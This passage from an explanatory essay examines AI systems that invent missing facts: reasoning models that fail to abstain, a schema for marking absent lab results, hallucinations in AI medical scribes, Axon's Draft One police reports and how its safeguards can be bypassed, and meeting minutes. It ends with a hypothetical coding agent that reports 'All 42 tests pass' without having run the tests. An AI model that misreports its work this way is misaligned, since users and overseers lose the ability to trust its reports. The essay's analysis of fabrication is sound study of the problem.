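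In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step before answering were worse at abstaining. They collected more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, for example because of missing details or false assumptions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, without mentioning the dog's weight. Two open models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing details, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on questions with answers, but generally did not improve their abstention and sometimes worsened it. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

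More recent work supports the idea that these models identify missing information but answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six open families with ordinary versions of the same models and with people. The reasoning models were worse than both at recognizing when to abstain, even though they typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. In Barali and Paudel's study, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mentioned the shortage of items before 88–89% of the lists it padded.

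Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models. GPT-6 Astra, which abstained most often on the Arctic questions, ran at high reasoning effort, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less willing to abstain. But a developer can't rely on reasoning to make up for a bad schema.

### A schema for the potassium result

A simple schema for the last line of the discharge summary might look like this:

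```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "potassium_on_discharge": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["potassium_on_discharge"]
}
```

Without a result, the model can only invent a number or break the format. A better schema asks for the evidence as well, and lets the model say that there is none:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "potassium_on_discharge": {
      "type": "object",
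      "properties": {
        "source": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
        "status": { "enum": ["observed", "not_available", "estimated"] },
        "value": { "type": ["number", "null"] }
      },
      "required": ["source", "status", "value"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["potassium_on_discharge"]
}
```

The prompt should explain what each status means:

| Status | When to use it | Value | Source |
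|---|---|---|---|
| observed | the documents state the result | the number | the exact words that state it |
| not_available | the documents provided contain no result | null | null |
| estimated | the number comes from other information | the estimate | the basis for the estimate |

For the woman in the example, the correct entry has the status "not_available" and null for both the value and the source. A similar entry for her sodium would have the value 138, the status "observed" and the source "Sodium on discharge: 138 mmol/L".

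Developers of medical software already use parts of this design. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) studies discharge summaries using a prompt that allows the answers "yes", "no" and "not_documented", and includes a warning that a condition's absence from a note does not mean "no". *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (2026) describes software for filling in medical research forms, with a prompt that defines "unknown" to mean the text doesn't provide enough information.

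The source field is based on *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for a study of prostate cancer records. *CONTEXT-PCa* requires the model to support every value with a word-for-word quotation, and the software replaces the value with null if it can't find the quotation in the record. In the format used here, the source comes before the value so that the model looks for evidence before it writes a number. This works only if the software generates the fields in that order.

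The model could quote the admission potassium exactly and still enter 2.9 as the discharge value, so the software or a person also has to check that the quotation refers to the right test at the right time. If any check fails, the software should change the status to "not_available", clear the other two fields and alert the clinician, instead of asking the model to try again.

The developer can then test the schema on summaries with known results, once with the result in the text and once without it. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes leaving out a value that the document contains from supplying one that it doesn't. A single accuracy score would combine these two errors.

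The "estimated" status can get lost when a value is copied, like any other hedge. Programs that read the field should therefore accept a value as a laboratory result only if its status is "observed". A hospital that doesn't want estimates among its laboratory results can remove "estimated" from the list.

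## Invented findings in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. This is like completing the discharge summary, except that the model's input is a conversation. Doctors learn a lot about a patient by looking, touching and listening, and they don't say all of it aloud.

### From the recording to the signed note

Suppose a man sees his doctor about stomach pain. The doctor asks some questions, presses on his abdomen without commenting, and says it is probably acid reflux. Speech recognition software transcribes a recording of the visit, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, and the doctor edits and signs it.

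*For the record*, a review of this technology for dentistry and wider healthcare, treats transcription and note-writing as separate steps. A good transcript is faithful to what people said, but a good note also requires judgment about what is relevant. If the software transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, the note will be wrong even if the model copies the transcript faithfully. Even when the transcript is correct, the model can leave out an allergy that the patient mentioned.

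When a note's template has a line for the abdomen but the transcript contains nothing to put there, the model may invent a finding such as "soft, no masses found", because notes about stomach pain often say something like that. An AI scribe works from sound alone, as *Beyond human ears* points out, so it can't tell whether the doctor felt nothing unusual, felt a lump but hasn't mentioned it yet, or never touched the patient.

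Writing "Abdomen not examined" would also be a fabrication, and in this case a false one. The model should instead mark the gap with a note such as "[no abdominal examination described in the recording]", which the doctor can replace with the finding. Doctors can avoid the problem by describing the examination aloud.

Models can also record what a patient said as examination findings. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. One scribe's note still had a physical examination section that described the rash. The description may have been accurate, but the note presented the patient's account as something the clinician had seen.

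Unclear audio can also lead AI scribes to invent facts. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one AI scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from somebody having a heart attack. In another case, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

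A reader can't always tell from the finished note which step failed. Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, became the antihistamine cetirizine, probably because the names sound alike. Another clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment given, an error that involved neither mishearing nor invention.

### What Ontario's auditor found

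The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes before approving them for its doctors. Every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its software produced, and medical professionals then checked them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, describes what they noticed about the 20 products that the province approved:

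- Nine products made things up. Some added treatment steps that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Others added findings, including "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed this.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

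Only the first group clearly involves fabrication, because a wrong drug may come from mishearing and a missing detail is an omission. Some products had more than one fault, so adding the three figures would count those products more than once.

A product could score zero on accuracy and still win approval, because the rules set an overall pass mark of 371 out of 530 points but no minimum for accuracy. Accuracy counted for 20 points, or about 4% of the total, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the process, rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

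The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had arisen in testing, not in real-world use, and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). Nobody found these particular errors in a patient's chart, but the test was meant to predict how the products would behave in practice, and the province later approved all 20. Doctors were also already using scribes. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, said her own doctor had one (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

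If anything, the conditions favored the vendors. They ran their software out of the evaluators' sight. They had to attest that the notes were unedited, but the auditor points out that they could have processed each recording several times. However, two simulated consultations are a very small sample. The tests are also well over a year old, and the products have probably changed since.

### Rates per sentence, per note and per product

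Nine products out of 20 is 45%, far higher than the 1.47% most often quoted for AI-written notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lower figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, mostly with different prompts and workflows for GPT-4, on 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

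The doctors found 191 sentences with hallucinations, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%), apparently as shares of all 191. Hallucinations in the plan can do harm because it often contains instructions to colleagues or the patient. Omissions were more common, affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but the doctors rated only 17% of them as major.

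These rates depended heavily on the set-up. One prompt produced four major hallucinations in 25 notes. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations. Several prompts included an instruction to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" for information missing from the transcript, so the average reflects some effort to prevent fabrication. As Fox and colleagues point out, the researchers were affiliated with a vendor, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

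Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot of an AI scribe in real visits at a Californian health system in 2024. The 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). In nine drafts (2.5%), they rated a hallucination 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5, meaning it risked serious or imminent harm if left in the note. The doctors rated drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed errors that a comparison with the recording would have revealed.

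At first sight, Asgari and colleagues' scribe looks about eight times as reliable as the one in California. But a note has many sentences, and one bad sentence is enough to make it a note with a hallucination. If each item has a probability p of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n items is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few notes, and it could not exceed 42%, because only 191 sentences across the 450 notes contained hallucinations. Measured by the share of notes with a hallucination, these notes may well have been worse than the Californian ones.

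By the same formula, the share of products found to hallucinate depends on how many notes from each are tested. A scribe that hallucinates in 11.5% of its notes has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in two notes, and a 91% chance in 20. If the vendors in Ontario submitted one note per recording, the nine products produced between 9 and 18 notes with hallucinations out of 40. With 20 recordings instead of two, the evaluators might have found hallucinations in notes from nearly every product.

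| Source | Published rate | Share of notes with invented content | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of sentences | about 35%, if spread evenly | doctors with the transcript |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% of notes | 11.5% | the doctor who saw the patient |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 45% of products | 23–45% | medical professionals |

Even the third column doesn't allow a fair ranking, because the checkers had different standards. Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had AI models search 565 notes for possible errors of every kind, including omissions, and had other model runs try to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. (The scribes had no access to patient records. Leaving out invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have supplied, lowers the figure to 24.8%.)

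They then took a sample of 115 notes and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. 28% of the notes had a confirmed error when the model was told to refute an error if there was any defensible way to do so, compared with 97% when it was told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Given this sensitivity, the wide range of published hallucination rates for medical summaries is unsurprising. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%.

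### Invented examinations and measurements

Most of these rates combine many kinds of error, and few researchers have counted invented examinations or measurements separately. Fox and colleagues did, under their stricter standard. Their search could report the same error more than once, so the counts of reports are higher than the number of distinct errors:

| Type of error | Reports | Consultations | Example |
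|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings from remote consultations | 42 | 10 | a telephone call written up with observed findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | a heart tracing still to be booked, recorded as performed that day |
| Distorted diabetes results | 21 | 4 | a blood sugar measure (HbA1c) of about 7.7%, recorded as 7.0% |
| Swelling or redness wrongly denied | 16 | 4 | inflamed knees, recorded as having neither |
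| Unmeasured or garbled vital signs | 13 | 4 | a temperature taken at home, recorded as an observed 13.7 °C |

The 42 reports of invented examinations cover about 13 distinct errors, all from two of the three scribes. The temperature error is easy to spot because no conscious patient would have a body temperature of 13.7 °C. The diabetes error is more dangerous because 7.0% is as plausible as 7.7%. The patient was recalling that result from memory, and the note should have stated this even if it had copied the number correctly.

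*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports the same faults in an outpatient trial. Of the staff who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said the hallucinations were frequent. The invented details included weights, blood pressures, drug allergies and investigations that nobody had discussed. The 47% is a share of staff, not of notes, so a single memorable error could count many times or not at all.

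The rates in some smaller studies are much lower. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists one by Song and colleagues (2025), in which a small Llama 3 model made something up in one note out of 50, describing procedures that had not taken place. It also lists Grolleau and colleagues (2026), who found hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25. AI scribes can also invent observations of a patient's manner, which psychiatrists depend on heavily. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* mentions a note that described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't.

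None of these figures measures how often a scribe invents an examination finding when the template has a field for one but the recording doesn't contain it. To calculate that rate, researchers would have to count the notes where this situation arises. If it arises in 5% of notes and the scribe invents a finding every time, only 5% of all its notes contain an invented finding, and the scribe looks fairly reliable. A hospital whose doctors examine patients in silence would see far more invented findings from the same software. Fox and colleagues couldn't calculate such a rate because they had no reliable record of which consultations were remote.

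### How good human notes are

Doctors' notes also contain errors, so an imperfect AI scribe could still be an improvement. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration compared the two in a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April and summarized by HealthDay (2026). Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored the notes on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points.

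The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. Across all cases, the largest differences were in thoroughness, where the AI notes scored 1.23 points lower on a five-point scale, and in organization and usefulness, where they scored just over one point lower. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes also scored lower on accuracy.

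Part of this gap may come from transcription. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recordings contained accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. The scoring method is also not very dependable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. *For the record* reports that in other studies, AI-written notes did well on organization and thoroughness, and reviewers often preferred them.

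The human note-takers in this study also worked from recordings, so the results don't show whether doctors write down examinations they never did. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) investigated that question in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, before language models wrote clinical notes. Twelve observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters, and the researchers compared the doctors' notes with what the observers had seen and heard. The observers could corroborate only 53.2% of the recorded examinations of parts of the body, such as the heart or the abdomen, and 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the doctors recorded asking about.

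The doctors didn't necessarily make up the other half. The observers may have missed things, and nine trainees may not be typical. Science Codex's *Inconsistencies between electronic health record, physicians' observed behaviors* mentions another possible reason for the mismatch, which is text that the record software fills in automatically. A doctor who opens a template with a full set of normal findings has to delete the ones that don't apply, which is easy to forget.

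The result from Berdahl and colleagues makes it hard to treat human notes as a reliable standard, but it doesn't show that AI scribes are better. Nearly half of the documented examinations lacked corroboration, compared with 1.47% of sentences in the study by Asgari and colleagues, but these rates aren't directly comparable because one is a share of examined body parts and the other is a share of sentences. Palm and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, compared AI and doctors' notes for the same visits and reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. However, they were evaluating their own company's product and measured hallucinations with a single yes-or-no question.

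Notes like the trainees' also end up in training data. If many of them report examinations that didn't happen, even a model that imitates them perfectly will report too many, which is one reason to train on corrected clinical summaries. An AI scribe could do better than the trainees by recording only the examinations that somebody described aloud and marking the rest as gaps. The doctor would then have to decide about each gap instead of leaving a default in place.

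### What a false finding can lead to

Suppose the man with stomach pain has a small lump that his doctor missed or never felt for. The AI-written note includes "no masses found", and the doctor signs it. Two months later the man sees a second doctor, who reads that his abdomen was normal and so orders no scan. The second doctor also copies the finding into a new note, so a third doctor sees what look like two normal examinations. A marked gap in the first note would have given the second doctor a reason to examine the man.

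Parts of this chain are well documented. AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government site on patient safety, warns that copying and pasting can perpetuate errors. It describes a study in which doctors' examination notes contained more inaccuracies after a hospital moved to electronic records, although the paper charts had more omissions. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54–78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. Health systems also bill from records, so they may charge for an examination that was never done.

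False statements from AI scribes have reached patients' records. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on a woman who agreed to AI transcription and then found a made-up claim about drug use in a medical letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a public body that represents patients, found that scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong in the records of the NHS, Britain's public health service.

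The severity ratings from Asgari and colleagues and from Taylor and colleagues are doctors' opinions about what could happen if nobody corrected the note, not evidence that patients were harmed. To document harm, someone would have to show that a clinician relied on a false entry and that the patient was worse off as a result. There may be few such cases, or few that anyone has noticed. The second doctor in the example, for instance, would have no reason to suspect the software. Leung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, point out that nobody systematically collects data on how often scribes contribute to clinical errors or bad outcomes.

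### Whether doctors catch the errors

Vendors and health officials usually answer concerns about AI scribes by saying that a clinician reviews every note. The doctor is well placed to do this because they have just seen the patient and know whether there was an examination. When Taylor and colleagues asked doctors to look for hallucinations, the doctors found some in one draft out of nine.

In ordinary use, some doctors may check notes less carefully. According to the vendor's data on 960 notes from that pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, because the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so notes described as "reviewed by a clinician" can differ greatly in how much the clinician changed.

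Even careful review would leave some errors at this scale. If the rated sample's rate of 2.5% held for all 7,545 drafts, about 190 would have contained a hallucination with a risk of serious harm. Doctors who caught 90% of these would still have signed about 19 in two months.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is 90%. Fox and colleagues did not measure what doctors catch, and call a study of this the obvious next step. Researchers could plant false findings in drafts and count how many remain after the doctor signs. A doctor would probably overlook "no masses found" more often than a temperature of 13.7 °C, because the note would say the same thing if the examination had taken place. Participants in a workshop run by the UK's medicines regulator also described a reliance bias, where clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Doctors could therefore miss a larger share of the errors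 when a scribe makes fewer of them.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Agreement was only fair, with a score of 0.24 where 1 would be perfect. In Fox and colleagues' own check, two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 errors they saw, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. Nearly all the errors may have been real, or people may tend to accept what they are asked to check. In the second case, they might also accept a plausible draft.

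Ontario's doctors received guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had reviewed them. The auditor recommended adding a confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to examine whether this was feasible. A confirmation box makes clear who is responsible, but a busy doctor can tick it without reading the note.

It may help more to tell doctors where to look. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medications, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans that the note presents as already carried out. In a companion study, they had language models compare notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. An automatic check is therefore better suited to catching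 invented findings than omissions, and it could highlight possible inventions before the doctor signs.

### Rules on AI scribes

In Great Britain, the medicines regulator does not consider a scribe a medical device if it summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review, according to Fox and colleagues. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none falls under medical device regulation. The rules seem to have loosened since April 2025, when NHS England told its organizations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category. Ontario's auditor cited that instruction as an example to follow.

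NHS England requires organizations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to audit their notes regularly, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate. The same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97% depending on the counting method, so a supplier can choose a method that flatters its product. A hospital should therefore ask how the supplier counted errors and whether it can see the instructions and examples.

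Australia's regulator treats an AI scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician didn't state, but not if it only transcribes. It isn't obvious how this applies to an invented examination finding, which is neither a diagnosis nor a recommendation but could lead to either. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had got as far as a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices by August 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are.

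Canada is expanding its use of AI scribes. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a national program is meant to give up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded 12-month license for a scribe from an approved vendor. Its advisers took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations, which Ontario's process did not require. Such tests should include a consultation in which nobody examines the patient. Any examination finding in the note would then be fabricated, and evaluators could see whether the software leaves a marked gap instead.

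## Police reports, meeting minutes and reports of work done

When an AI scribe leaves a gap in a clinical note, the doctor who saw the patient can fill it. Other records differ in who observed the facts and in whether anybody can still supply them:

| Record | Who observed the facts | What the model has | Who can fill a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | the officer at the scene | a transcript of body-camera audio | the officer, from memory or the video |
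| Meeting minutes | everyone present | a recording or transcript | the chair or another participant |
| Report of work done | whoever did the work, if anyone did | the log of its own actions | the model, by doing the work |

### How Draft One drafts a police report

Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras, sells the most prominent software for drafting police reports, Draft One. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads the audio and transcribes it, and five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. They can also dictate or type extra details. A language model then writes a narrative of up to about 800 words, by default in the first person, as if the officer had written it. The officer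 edits the draft, types their name under a statement that it is accurate, and submits it.

The model doesn't use the video. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, a deputy police chief in Anchorage explained that if officers "saw something but didn't say it," the camera won't know. What officers see can matter a great deal. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode on this software, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gives the example of a person who sweats and keeps looking around while answering questions. Axon advises officers to describe their observations aloud so that the transcript includes them, but an officer may not want to tell a suspect that he looks as if he is lying.

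When the audio lacks a necessary detail, Draft One is supposed to insert a bracketed prompt. A sample traffic stop report in Axon's *Study Overview* includes "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]". The prompt marks the gap and normally goes to the one person who knows the answer.

Axon defends the design by saying that the model drafts only what the evidence supports and the officer supplies the rest. According to its product sheet, *Draft One*, the company has turned "creativity" off to prevent speculation, and officers must fill in the blanks and sign off on every report. Axon's Spitzer-Williams told Police Magazine that the company wants to save officers time but also include enough "friction points" that they take each step seriously.

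The prompts are a better way to handle missing facts than the "creativity" setting. That setting probably reduces the randomness in how the software picks words, which would make drafts more consistent but wouldn't give the model any more evidence. The important figures are how often Draft One inserts a prompt when a fact is missing and how often it makes something up, but neither the user guide nor the product sheet gives them.

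### How a prompt can fail

The software shows an error message if an officer tries to submit a report that still contains an [INSERT] prompt. Marked gaps often go unnoticed, and the error message prevents that. But the software checks only whether the prompt is still there, and as EFF points out, officers can quickly delete the prompts instead of answering them. The report then goes through without a reason for the warning, and nothing in it shows that the reason is missing.

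A prompt can also encourage an officer to make something up. The sample draft has a prompt for "any final instructions or safety advice given to the driver". An officer who can't remember giving any might write "I told him to slow down", because that is what officers usually say. The officer has filled the gap as a model would, with a likely detail that nobody remembers. A more neutral prompt would be "[No safety advice in the recording. Add any that you remember giving.]"

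Officers might also lie deliberately. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) warns that officers who review the footage before giving their account can learn what the camera missed. A list of prompts could give them similar information. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account of the incident and let software transcribe and tidy it. If the agency keeps the audio, anyone can later compare it with the report.

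The prompt may also reach someone who can't answer it. By default, officers can draft only from recordings assigned to them, but an agency can let them use any recording they have permission to access. Each new user role an agency creates can read transcripts and use Draft One but can't watch the video unless an administrator allows it. If an agency expands access to recordings but doesn't let a new role watch video, someone in that role who wasn't at the scene could draft a first-person report from footage they can't watch, and would be unable to answer a prompt about what the driver looked like.

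### Safeguards that agencies can switch off

Draft One has several other safeguards, but agencies control most of them:

| Safeguard | Default | What the agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Officer signs a statement of accuracy | on | the wording |
| No drafts for felonies or arrests | on | it can allow both |
| Obvious errors planted in the draft | optional | whether to use them |
| Minimum share of words changed | optional | 10% to 40%, and whether to block the report or just warn |
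| Disclosure of AI use at the start or end | optional | the wording, though officers can delete it |
| Storage of the original draft | off | whether to store it and when to delete it |

A planted error might be a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit or copy the draft until they remove it, which shows that they at least looked for it. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies wouldn't use this feature. Axon executives also said that most agencies using Draft One at the time had lifted the limits on incident types. These statements are about two years old, so agencies' choices may have changed.

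Even when agencies use them, these safeguards don't test whether the officer remembers the incident. An officer who has forgotten it can still spot the squirrels. The minimum-change rule gives officers some reason to answer a prompt, because replacing the prompt with new text counts as a change and deleting it does not. But rearranging sentences also counts, so an officer could delete every prompt and still meet the target.

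Copying the text may also bypass some of the checks. Many agencies keep reports in another company's software, so their officers copy the narrative out of Draft One. The user guide states that planted errors block both copying and submission, but it mentions the check for leftover [INSERT] prompts only for submission. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before they have to sign anything.

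In 2025, EFF concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. When it asked agencies for AI-drafted reports, some couldn't find them. According to EFF's guide to requesting these records, police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list of the reports, but the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, searched for the words "Draft One", which its officers had to include in a disclosure. Police in Frederick, Colorado, could also find the reports this way until they turned off the automatic disclosure.

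Axon has since fixed part of this. The 2026 user guide describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's officers, and since December 2025 agencies in the United States have been able to store original drafts. But the system still doesn't keep the details that officers dictate or type before the model writes the draft. If a stored draft contains a fact that isn't in the transcript, a reviewer can't tell whether the officer added it or the model made it up.

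### Effects on quality and memory

Adams et al. had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. Officers had used the AI tool Draft One for 20 of them, according to the ACLU. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete and less accurate. The drop in accuracy was enough to move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. But the supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, and they were no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones.

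This is moderate evidence that Draft One made the reports worse. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.038, but accuracy was one of six ratings. If Draft One had no effect and the ratings were independent, at least one of the six would have a p-value this low about 21% of the time. All six ratings were worse for the Draft One reports, although a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. The supervisors also weren't at the incidents, so they could only rate how accurate the reports seemed. An invented detail that fits the rest of the story could improve that rating.

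According to Police Magazine, Axon's own double-blind study found that Draft One's narratives were as good as or better than officers' on five measures, including completeness. These results conflict with those of Adams et al., whose study has the advantage of not being run by Axon, but neither result measures how many facts were invented.

Ian Adams, the trial's lead researcher, told Just Science that it also found Draft One didn't save time. About half of the officers who used it thought it did. The agency decided not to deploy the software after being quoted a price equal to about 11% of the budget it had left once it had paid its staff. If an agency buys the software to save time, officers will be under pressure to rush their answers to its prompts, because answering each one carefully takes time.

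Officers fill gaps in a draft from memory, and reading the draft can change what they remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 participants an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested the effect of an AI-generated report a day later. Errors in such a report could distort people's memory, according to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Active review was one of two safeguards that gave partial protection. The participants had only read about the incident, so the effect on an officer who was there may be smaller. It would still be sensible for officers to record what they remember before they see a draft.

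An [INSERT] prompt works as a marked gap only if someone who observed the fact receives the prompt while they still remember, and the software distinguishes an answer from a deletion. Draft One usually meets the first condition but not the second. Axon could fix this by requiring officers who delete a prompt to choose a reason, such as "did not happen" or "don't remember", and saving that reason with the report.

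### Disclosure and draft laws in California and Utah

*California SB 524* requires police agencies to have a policy under which every AI-drafted report names the program and states that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign the report to verify that the facts are true and correct. For as long as agencies keep the final report, they must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. According to the legal guide *SB 524*, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and also covers software that writes up an officer's dictated report.

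Deleted prompts remain visible in the stored draft. If a draft contained "[INSERT justification for the search]" and the final report has no justification, a defense lawyer who obtains both can ask why. Stanley reports that before Axon offered storage, one of its executives said the company deliberately didn't keep drafts, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Agencies in California have to turn on Axon's draft storage to comply, because it is off by default. Another option deletes a draft along with the recordings behind it. Axon advises agencies that keep reports longer than recordings not to use this option, because it would delete the draft too early.

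Utah's requirements are looser. Since May 2025, the State of Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required a disclaimer on police records containing AI-generated content, and authors must certify that they have reviewed the records for accuracy. It doesn't require agencies to keep drafts, so there may be no evidence that a prompt was deleted.

A second Utah bill, the State of Utah's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish which safeguards they required, which they didn't use and which their staff could turn off. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it 28–0, but the House defeated it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause.

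### Minutes of a meeting whose outcome is missing

Suppose a residents' association is voting on a new roof. The chair asks, "All those in favor?" and the recording stops. The template for the minutes has lines for the decision, the person responsible and the deadline.

A model that writes "The motion carried" would probably be right, because most motions that reach a vote pass. A count such as "7 to 2" is harder to guess, like the potassium value, because many numbers are plausible. After writing that the motion carried, the model may add that the treasurer will get three quotes by Friday, because minutes often continue that way. Even a complete recording might not include the result of the vote, since people may vote by raising their hands and the chair may just say "Good, thank you".

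A model may well notice that the outcome is missing, as many did in the test by Muhamed and colleagues, but the rest of the template can still lead it to make errors. If a template requires three action items, the model may list three even if the group agreed on only one, given the padded lists that Barali and Paudel found. Some of the extra items may be real sentences from the meeting, such as "somebody should look at the gutters". Abandoned proposals, like the thumb splint in the clinical note, are another likely source of error because meetings contain many of them.

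Neither study gives a rate for invented decisions, owners or deadlines in minutes. To measure one, researchers could take recordings of meetings with known outcomes, cut them off just before each decision, and compare the minutes a model writes from the cut and full recordings. They should count the three kinds of detail separately, because a model might note that the vote is missing and still assign the work to the treasurer.

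Missing facts are easier to recover for minutes than for police reports because several people at the meeting can supply them. The model can write "[recording ends before the result of the vote]" and send the draft to the chair the same day. Waiting until the group approves the minutes at its next meeting is riskier, because by then the treasurer may have acted on the vote, for example by hiring a roofer, and people may remember the result differently.

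As in the discharge summary, the placeholder should describe the source. "[No owner named in the recording]" is safer than "No owner assigned", because somebody may have volunteered after the recording stopped. The note also lets the group choose an owner now, whereas a police officer can't choose a missing fact about last night's traffic stop.

### Reports of work that never happened

A programmer asks a coding agent, a model that can run commands, to fix a rounding error. The agent edits the code and reports, "Fixed. All 42 tests pass." If it ran the tests, it only had to copy this result from their output, but otherwise it made the result up.

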